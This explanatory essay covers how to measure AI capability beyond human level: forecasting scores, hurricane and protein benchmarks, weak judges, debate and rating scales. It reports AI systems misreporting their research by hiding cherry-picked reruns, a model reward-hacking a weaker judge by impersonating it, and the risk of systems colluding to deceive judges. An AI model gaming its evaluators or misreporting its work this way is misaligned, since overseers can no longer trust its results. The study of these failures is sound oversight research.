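The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the 80% forecast scores 0.64 and the 60% forecast scores 0.36, which is better.

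Suppose the true chance was 80%. The first forecaster's average score would be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and the second's would be 0.20. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give the general rule for a forecast p of an event with true probability q:

expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. The other term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it.

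Nobody knows q for most real questions, so we can't tell what a perfect forecaster would have scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive on questions about whether the sun will rise. Outcomes can show that a new version of a system forecasts better than the old one on the same questions, but not how much improvement is still possible.

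### How many outcomes it takes to see a small gain

A gap of 0.01 between two mean Brier scores is what a forecaster loses by being 10 percentage points off on every question. When two forecasts differ by δ, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2δ√(q(1 − q)), which is at most δ. Over N independent questions, the standard uncertainty of the mean difference is therefore at most δ/√N. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses this to separate luck from skill in a football prediction tournament. If the forecasts typically differ by 0.1, a gap of 0.01 equals two standard uncertainties when

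2 × 0.1/√N = 0.01, or N = 400

Even with 400 questions, a real gap of 0.01 would pass that threshold only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov require an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using a slightly easier threshold. Assuming that the forecasts differ by 0.15, they calculate that this takes 1,392 questions.

Real forecasts fall between these figures. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini on 1,417 questions. The newer version was better by 0.009 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.016), which implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 per question. With that much variation, a gap of 0.01 would reach two standard uncertainties after about 700 questions, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,100.

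The score has no human ceiling, but detecting an improvement takes more questions as forecasters get better, so the last gains would be very hard to detect. Someone who is always δ away from the true probability scores δ² worse on average than a perfect forecaster, but the noise in that gap shrinks only in proportion to δ. The two-standard-uncertainty rule therefore requires N = 4/δ² questions. Showing that a perfect forecaster is better takes 400 questions if the rival is 10 percentage points off, 1,600 if the rival is 5 points off, and 40,000 if the rival is 1 point off.

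Forecasters also have to wait for the outcomes. Liptay and colleagues avoid this wait by giving models questions from October 2025 that had resolved by December, along with an archive of web pages saved at the start of that period. This works only for models whose training data ends before the period begins. Claude Opus 4.7, whose data runs to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of later events. Each new generation of models therefore needs new questions. The researchers also had to drop 82 of their original 1,499 questions, for reasons such as ambiguous wording or a risk that the recorded outcome was wrong.

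### AI forecasters and the best human ones

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others automatically from databases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

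The human side of the comparison is its weak point. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so comparing their scores requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises this objection. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound and the institute makes much the same point.

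A superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one would be 64%. The results are also biased towards the near future. When Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* examined them, only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

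Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a better design. It gives AI systems ("bots") and ten professional forecasters the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores of a team of the best bots against the professional team. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
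|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The rise since 2025 is far too large to be luck, but it is much harder to tell who is ahead now. In spring 2026 the teams shared 99 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference between their scores ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been ahead. With that spread, it would take about 1,300 shared questions, or 13 tournaments of that size, for a one-point lead to reach two standard uncertainties, and by then the bots would be using different models. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

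### Hurricanes

A hurricane forecast can be checked against the actual storm within days. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model's forecasts with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September 2026, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about as accurately.

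The center's forecasters have used AI models since June 2025 and rank DeepMind's among their best tools. Even with access to such models, their official forecasts of storms' paths would have been more accurate if they had followed DeepMind's more closely. This is good evidence of forecasting ability beyond the best human standard, and obtaining it didn't require a better forecaster than the model.

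Part of a season is a small sample, however. The center issues a new forecast every six hours, so a five-day storm produces 20 of them, but one unexpected turn can make many of them wrong. If the errors in those 20 forecasts had an average correlation of 0.5, the forecasts would be equivalent to only about two independent ones, by the formula Kohli used for panels of judges. Ten such storms would produce 200 forecasts but only the equivalent of about 19 independent tests.

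Analysts at the center also have to judge where the storm was and how strong it was. They use satellites, aircraft and other instruments, and revise the record after the season. Far from land, they often estimate wind speed from the pattern of the clouds. DeepMind's model learned from records of past storms made in much the same way, so if the analysts consistently overestimated the winds in some kind of storm, the model could learn that error and score better because of it. This is much less of a worry for a storm's path, because a satellite image usually shows roughly where the storm is.

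### Protein structures that nobody has published

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well computers can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have just solved or expect to solve soon. The organisers release only the sequences and collect predictions before the structures become public, so contestants can't look up the answer or adjust their predictions to fit it. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the structures without knowing who made which prediction.

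To calculate the main score, the assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure. They work out the share of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions, then average the four shares. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If the shares are 80%, 95%, 98% and 100%, the score is about 93.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. The organisers informally regarded about 90 as comparable with experiment, so a disagreement between the two could now be due to an error in the experiment. *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-electron microscopy structure determination* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers then gave AlphaFold's predictions to laboratories that had not managed to solve seven of the target structures.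 The predictions helped to solve four of these and improved another structure that a laboratory had already solved, so the system being tested helped correct the experimental results used to score it.

Experimental error also limits how much further progress the contest can measure. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, found that two structures of the same protein from different crystals typically differ by about 0.6 Å. If the two structures have independent errors of equal size, each error is about 0.4 Å. AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from published structures by 1.0 Å, so their own error was roughly √(1.0² − 0.4²), or 0.9 Å. Experiments were still a good test of predictions with errors that large. But a perfect prediction would appear to be off by 0.4 Å,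 and one with an error of 0.2 Å would appear to be off by 0.45 Å.

Some of the 0.6 Å isn't error, because a protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. The assessors have to specify which shape they want before they can call a prediction wrong, just as someone stating the length of the steel rod has to specify the temperature.

### Below the published structure

A published structure is an interpretation of other data. For most proteins, crystallographers fire X-rays through a crystal and record thousands of spots of varying brightness. They then look for an arrangement of atoms that would produce those spots. Anyone with the recorded spots can test a rival arrangement by calculating how strong each spot should be:

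R = Σ|observed − calculated| / Σ observed

Here "observed" and "calculated" are amplitudes, the square roots of the spots' brightness. If four spots have amplitudes of 100, 80, 60 and 40 and a structure predicts 90, 85, 50 and 45, R is 30/280, or about 0.11. To detect overfitting, crystallographers usually set aside 5–10% of the spots and never use them to adjust the structure. If an AI system's structure disagrees with the published one, a referee can adjust both in the same way and see which better predicts the spots set aside, whose brightness neither the laboratory nor the AI system chose.

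Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions and laboratories' published structures with 102 maps of electron density in crystals. The maps were calculated without using the published structures. The published structures matched them better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. A future system's predictions might match better than the published structures, and the same test would show it.

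To turn the spots into a map, crystallographers also need the phase of each X-ray wave, which the detector doesn't record. They often take phases from a similar structure or an AlphaFold prediction, and errors in that model can leave traces in the map. If the phases come from an AlphaFold prediction, the map is no longer independent of the system it is supposed to check.

The software can be wrong too. *A Scientist's Nightmare* (Miller, 2006) describes how the crystallographer Geoffrey Chang had to retract five papers because a program in his laboratory had swapped two columns of data, which inverted the structures. The error came to light only after a Swiss group published a conflicting structure of a related protein. Checking a prediction against raw data relies less on human judgement, but the instruments and programs involved still need calibration.

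### When the system runs the experiment

Machine learning researchers can find out whether a new training method works by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used this kind of experiment to test whether AI systems can do original research. The group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. The benchmark was the improvement from SDPO, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

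GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. In their own write-ups, both systems made their methods look far better. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

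Even when experiments serve as the standard, whoever reports them can choose which runs to report. Suppose a method has no effect and its results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will, on average, show a gain of about 1.5 points. If someone else then runs the same method afresh, the expected gain is zero. A reviewer can do this without being a better researcher than the system, but must control the final test and supply the computing time. Supplying the computing time may become the harder part, since ten projects of this size with five repeats each would take 150,000 processor-hours.

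People also had to decide what counted as a gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower, and comparing the methods after similar training times cut the figure to 15%. They also had to judge whether the method was new. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, later scored higher than either system, but it had apparently learned about SDPO in training and based its method on that. The score correctly recorded a better-trained model, but it was poor evidence that Astra had become better at inventing things.

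### Many causes, or no outcome at all

Outcomes are harder to use when the system's answer is only one of many causes. If a patient recovers after following an AI system's advice, the patient might have recovered anyway. A hospital can address this by randomly assigning patients to get advice from either the system or a doctor. But if 72% of the first group and 70% of the second would recover, the trial would need about 4,100 patients in each group for that gap to be twice its standard uncertainty. Such a trial would be far harder to arrange for advice to a government on how to fight a war, because a war can't be split into separate cases and assigned at random.

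Some questions have no outcome we can use to check the answers. Forecasts for 2100 will resolve too late to help anyone choose a model now. Consistency checks can find contradictions between these forecasts today, but can't show which one is right. A legal argument may win in court, but the verdict is another human judgement. No event will show whether an essay on justice is good.

Even research on AI contains many questions of this kind. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that tests with easily verified results cover only a narrow part of that research. In its two case studies, AI agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but no single number could show whether they had answered the questions well, so the papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both results.

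## Can a weaker judge grade a stronger system?

When nobody can prove an answer right or wait for an outcome, a person or another AI model has to read the work and grade it. People assess most advice, analysis and long reports this way. The researchers who gave AI agents their own unpublished questions and rejected the answers knew the subject better than the agents did. A judge who knows less than the system has to rely more on how an answer looks.

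### What judges reward besides quality

AI judges often favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, cite studies in which models preferred their own answers, longer answers and answers with lists, or changed their verdict when the options were reordered. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of decisions that company executives face, tried one leading model as a judge, and the model showed the known biases at the first attempt.

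A judge's bias distorts a comparison only if it affects the systems unequally. This is a common problem because new versions often differ from old ones in the features that judges favour. Suppose a new version is no better than the old one but writes longer reports, and the judge picks the longer report 60% of the time. The new version will appear to beat the old one by 60 to 40.

Correcting a judge for length can make it less accurate, because a longer answer may contain more of value. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between the length of machine-written summaries and the quality scores that people gave them. Correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. On another test, where length was unrelated to quality, the same correction helped. An evaluator can't tell which case applies without quality scores from someone who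 doesn't share the judge's preference for long answers, and the people who scored the summaries may have shared it.

People also judge by what they already believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, were more likely to accept a specific false claim that fitted it. Human panels are also hard to keep stable. *EuroExec* notes that a second group of experts would give different scores, and that an organisation loses access to the first group over time. The organisation then can't grade a later model on the same terms.

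These biases do more damage when a developer trains a system to get high grades from the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the only judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to monitor the training. After an early peak, the share of right answers fell while the judge's grades kept rising, so anyone who saw only the grades would have reported a capability gain. The system had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge in about 90% of its answers.

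### How many true labels a judge can replace

Evaluators can correct a biased judge if they have some true labels, meaning verdicts they know to be right. The judge grades every answer, trusted experts grade a small random sample, and evaluators compare the two sets of grades on that sample to estimate the judge's bias. If the judge passes 90% of 100,000 answers, but on the sample passes 5 percentage points fewer than the experts do, the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 95%.

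Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much work this saves. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If n true labels would give some level of precision without a judge, then even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best unbiased correction still needs

n(1 − ρ²)

true labels. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge grades the system's answers no more accurately than the system answers the questions, provided the judge is right at least half the time. So even the best correction can't cut the number of true labels by more than half.

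A good system rarely fails, and a judge no more accurate than the system makes at least as many mistakes as the system does. Suppose a system answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge grades 50 answers wrongly. At best, the judge catches all 50 real failures and its 50 mistakes are all false alarms. Half of its 100 flags are still wrong, and only someone with the true labels could discover this.

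The table shows how many true labels the experts would need to measure this system's accuracy with a standard uncertainty of half a percentage point.

| Judge | True labels needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,900 |
| 50 mistakes per 1,000 answers, all false alarms | 1,000 |
| 50 mistakes, half of them missed failures | about 1,470 |
| 5 mistakes, all false alarms | about 180 |

In general, if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is at most 1, using the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. Dorner and colleagues tested this limit on MMLU and on chatbot answers that experts had compared. With yes/no verdicts, the reduction was less than a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little, but the reduction was still less than a factor of two when the system was stronger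 than the judge.

A judge's overall rate of agreement with experts is a poor guide to its usefulness. A judge that agrees with experts on 85% of answers could score one system 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, so its agreement rate guarantees the right ranking only when the experts' scores for the two systems are more than 30 points apart.

The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, as it is for a proof checker. The limit also assumes that evaluators learn the judge's error rates only from the true labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of correct and false passes in the estimate, and reliable outside knowledge of those rates could further reduce the number of true labels needed. But rates measured on an older system may not hold for a better one. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out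 in *JudgeBench* that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges.

The theorem applies to human judges too. If the only people available are less accurate than the system, their verdicts can replace at most half of the true labels, and someone more accurate has to supply the rest.

### Experts as a temporary standard

Experts are still better than AI systems at many tasks, so researchers can use them now to test methods meant for when AI systems have caught up. In an experiment called sandwiching, the system's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the system to answer questions, and researchers score their answers against the experts'. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalised a year later.

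Suppose the non-experts alone are right 55% of the time, the system 70% and the experts 90%. If the non-experts reach 70% with the system's help, they may have just copied its answers. If they reach 85%, they have caught many of its mistakes. Experts might then be able to use the same method on a system better than themselves.

The experts serve as the reference weight, since they are better than anything else in the experiment and take no part in it until the results are in. In practice, researchers often replace the experts with questions whose answers are known, and the non-experts with weaker AI models. This costs less, but it doesn't show whether people would do as well as the weaker models.

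### Two debaters in front of a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so that the judge could settle questions too hard for it to answer alone. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one system argues for a single answer while the judge asks it questions. In most experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

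In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the stories, debated for three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine.

| What the judge had | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
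|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when the researchers made the consultants more persuasive.

These gains are large, but when the judge can't see the story, debate helps partly by showing the judge the relevant passages. A judge of a superhuman system may be able to read everything and still not understand it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, and on most of them the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Debate was better than consultancy, but often no better than letting the judge answer alone. Of the judges weaker than the debaters, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0's improvement could have been due to chance,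 and Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse. When the judges couldn't see the article they were asked about, debate helped most of them, but reading the article helped more.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultants choose which answer to defend. The judges believed the consultants about as readily when they chose the wrong answer as when they chose the right one. The judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice when a second debater challenged it.

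In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate works. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The judge's score averaged how well it identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones. Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added almost nothing.

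Debate made no difference with the other two pairs. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge could not improve by accepting the critic's word. The judge in each pair also did less checking of its own when there was a critic. In one pair, the judge had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

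The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro and colleagues, who ran experiments with 507 people. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. When groups voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

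The first result is weaker than it looks. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 is only 1.5 standard errors above what guessing would give. The group also began below 50%, so anything that made people doubt their first answers would have moved the group towards 50%, even if the arguments didn't help them find the truth.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative in which two systems work through their disagreement together instead of arguing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but the two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The method also depends on the two systems disagreeing, so it would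 never reveal an error they share.

Debate may be more useful in training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their 2026 mathematics experiment and trained it alongside the system, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held up instead of falling. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained on the true answers. But the critic needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

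### As the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between judge and debaters. They rated models on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On a test of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. On another set of questions, general ability made little difference in either role.

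Engels and colleagues used these trends to calculate how often a chain of oversight would succeed, where a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of three checks succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. With the best number of checks, a chain of debates spanning 400 points would succeed 51.7% of the time, and less often for stronger systems. Guessing at random in a single debate between two answers would succeed 50% of the time. The calculation assumes that the fitted trends continue and that the debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

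However, the critic's advantage at recognising wrong solutions may matter more than its advantage at solving problems. It was the better predictor of success across the five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In one pair, the debater could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%, yet debate improved the judge's score by 14 points. In another, the debater could solve 65% of the programming problems and the judge 52%, and debate had no effect on the judge's score.

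An extra round of argument may also make up for a weaker judge. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The system learned to fool the weakened judge sooner, but letting the system reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

### Students that outgrow their supervisor

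A weak judge's verdicts might also be good enough to train a system that is better than the judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model as the supervisor and a much larger one as the student. They trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure of success was

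performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions. This is probably because GPT-4 had already learned much of what it needed, and the labels mainly served to identify the task.

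The student had improved on its supervisor, much as the thermoscope improved on touch, but Burns and colleagues could tell only because they had the true labels. If they had graded the student against the supervisor's labels, it would have lost points for every supervisor mistake it corrected, as it would with any faulty answer key.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offers a theory in which, under certain assumptions, a student's gain over its supervisor roughly equals the amount by which the two disagree. A developer can measure this disagreement without an answer key. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites several papers from 2025 that extend the theory to other kinds of model and other measures of error. Checking that the assumptions hold for a particular system is much harder than measuring the disagreement.

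Other researchers have changed what the supervisor provides. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model only comments on the strong model's answers. The strong model revises its answers using these comments and is then trained to give equally good answers without them. The weak model doesn't have to produce the right answer, but its comments must not be misleading.

Burns and colleagues also point out two ways in which their experiment was easier than supervising a superhuman system. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at these tasks, but no such text exists for abilities that nobody has. GPT-4's training text also probably contained few examples of a small model's mistakes, while a future system trained on human writing will see many human mistakes and may learn to reproduce them.

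### From known answers to unknown ones

Researchers validate all these methods in cases where they know the right answer, hoping that people can also trust them in cases where nobody does. Burden discusses this as external validity, using the example of an intelligence test that works well for people. A dog would score zero, partly because dogs can't read, though dogs clearly have some intelligence.

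Some of these methods worked on one task with known answers but not on another. GPT-4 recovered much of the gap on language tasks, but large models recovered little when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Debate greatly improved accuracy when the judge couldn't see the text, but it helped little or not at all on many tasks where the judge could see everything. Correcting for length helped on one test and hurt on another. So a method that has worked on mathematics and programming may not work on business advice, where Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

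Trusting a judging method is more reasonable if it has passed tests harder than its intended use. A developer who wanted today's models to judge the next generation could first have much older models judge today's, on questions with known answers. If the error rate barely rose as the capability gap between judge and model widened, using the method across a smaller gap would be a modest step. If it rose steeply, the developer would at least know roughly how far to trust the method. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the related problem of whether specially trained judges remain valid as the models they grade change.

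Evaluators can also create known answers within the real task. They could change a figure or reverse a conclusion in a system's report on a company and see whether the judge notices, much as Huang and colleagues hid false claims among those they gave to experts. If the judge caught 45 of 50 planted errors, it would probably miss about a tenth of similar errors in other reports. It might miss a much larger share of errors that are too subtle for the evaluators to think of.

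Another approach relies less on the judge's overall impression. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person should accept a system's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. Several checks are much stronger than one only if no single mistake can get past them all, as with the different ways of measuring the Avogadro constant.

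Any of these validations can become invalid if the developer then trains the system against the judge. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, the judge was fairly reliable at the start of training and much less so later, although it had not changed. Testing the judge only before training would have missed this, so evaluators have to test it again on the trained system's new answers, using true labels for those answers.

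## Can gains be put on one scale after systems pass the human range?

A test can show that a new system is better than an old one without showing how much better. To state the size of a gain, evaluators need a scale, and most scales for AI start from something people can do. Makers of thermometers had a similar problem when they wanted to measure temperatures beyond the range of their existing thermometers.

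### Joining two thermometers

Mercury boils at about 356 °C, far below the temperature of a pottery kiln. In 1782 the English potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring the heat of kilns with clay, which shrinks when fired. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) describes the method. Wedgwood moulded pieces of clay to fit the widest part of a tapering brass gauge. After firing, a piece fitted a narrower part of the gauge, and he read the heat from the marks there. The clay did not expand again as it cooled, so the gauge never had to go into the kiln.

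Wedgwood wrote that the shrinkage "proceeds regularly, as the heat increases" (quoted in NYU's notes on Chang's book). He could not test this without a second thermometer that worked in a kiln.

Wedgwood also wanted to convert his degrees to Fahrenheit. Clay starts to shrink only at red heat, by which point mercury has boiled, so he could not measure any temperature with both. He linked the two scales through the expansion of a piece of silver, which he compared with mercury at low temperatures and with clay at high ones. He concluded that his zero was 1,077.5 °F and that each of his 240 degrees equaled 130 °F, which put the top of the scale above 32,000 °F. Sharpgiving's *Illustration of Wedgwood scale* notes that his starting point and his melting points for metals were all too high. He put silver's melting point at 28 degrees, or about 4,700 °F, but silver melts at 1,763 °F.

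Extending a scale from a short overlap magnifies errors. Suppose the ranges of two thermometers overlap between 250 and 350 °C, and comparing them at each end of the overlap has a standard uncertainty of 1°. If a straight line through those two points is extended to 1,350 °C, the uncertainty there is √(10² + 11²), or about 15°. That is the best case, because it assumes the true relation is a straight line, which it may not be.

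According to Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace*, serious doubts about the clay arose only after Wedgwood died in 1795. The French chemist Guyton de Morveau built a rival thermometer from platinum, which expands when heated. Other scientists estimated high temperatures from the amount of ice a hot object melted, the time it took to cool, or the expansion of air. Chang considers each of these methods as poorly established as Wedgwood's. But their results roughly agreed and put furnace temperatures far below his, and the methods had little in common that could have caused them all to make the same error. The clay had still worked well enough in Wedgwood's own pottery, where he mostly needed to tell one firing from another.

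### Engines that only other engines can test

Chess players have a scale that continues past the best human. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it for people. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will take a share

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points, where a win is worth one point and a draw half. For a lead of 200, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 76%. After each game, both ratings move in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. If the multiplier is 20, the favourite gains 4.8 points for winning and loses 15.2 for losing.

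Chess engines that no person can beat can still earn ratings by playing each other, because counting wins doesn't require understanding the moves. CCRL (2026), a list of engine ratings, put Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in May 2026, based on nearly two million games among 2,782 programs. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 910 points lower would be expected to score about one point in 190 games, but applying it here assumes that the human and engine ratings are on the same scale.

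It may not be possible, because the rating formula uses only differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every chess engine would leave every prediction about engines unchanged, so their games against each other can't show how high the whole list should sit. Kominek's *Real engine ELO* quotes a history of the Swedish list SSDF, whose keepers repeatedly lowered all its ratings to match human ones, by about 70 points in 1989 and another 100 in 2000.

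Even the size of a rating point can vary between scales. Computer Chess Index (2026) ran some of its engines on Lichess, a website where people also play, and found that dividing its own ratings by 1.8225 and adding 987 roughly gave the Lichess ratings. A 400-point lead on the index is therefore a lead of about 219 on Lichess. By Elo's formula, the stronger engine should win 91% of the available game points with a 400-point lead, but 78% with a 219-point lead.

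To link engine ratings to human ratings again, Kaufman (2021), in *Humanized Engine Rating List*, used a stand-in for a top human player. He slowed the engine Leela to around ten positions a second and had other engines play 200-game matches against it. This is the same idea as Wedgwood's silver, and its accuracy depends on how closely the slowed engine resembles a person. Kaufman also estimated that people play about 160 points better in 15-minute games than in 3-minute ones, though another forum member asked how he got that number. If he is right, the rating gap between people and engines depends on the time limit.

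The size of a rating lead also depends on how draws are counted. Suppose an engine plays 1,000 games against a rival, wins 18, loses 2 and draws the rest. It takes 50.8% of the points, a lead of about 6 rating points. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Blass proposes replaying every drawn game until somebody wins. The same engine would then win about nine games in ten, and its lead would be about 380 points. Rebel13 (2021) compared two lists that used different software to calculate ratings. One showed a gain of 585 points for the best engines since 2006 and the other 778, possibly because of how the software counts draws.

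According to a post on Lichess, the main engine tournament avoids this problem by having a human panel pick 50 openings that give one side an advantage about halfway between a draw and a win. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, so an engine can come out ahead by winning with the better side and drawing with the worse one. This reveals gains that would not show up in ordinary games. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that neither engine would have reached such positions from the normal start, so the tournament may be measuring something other than skill at chess. Ordinary games also have a ceiling if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, because no engine could score more than half the points against one that never made a mistake.

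### Joining tests through the models that took both

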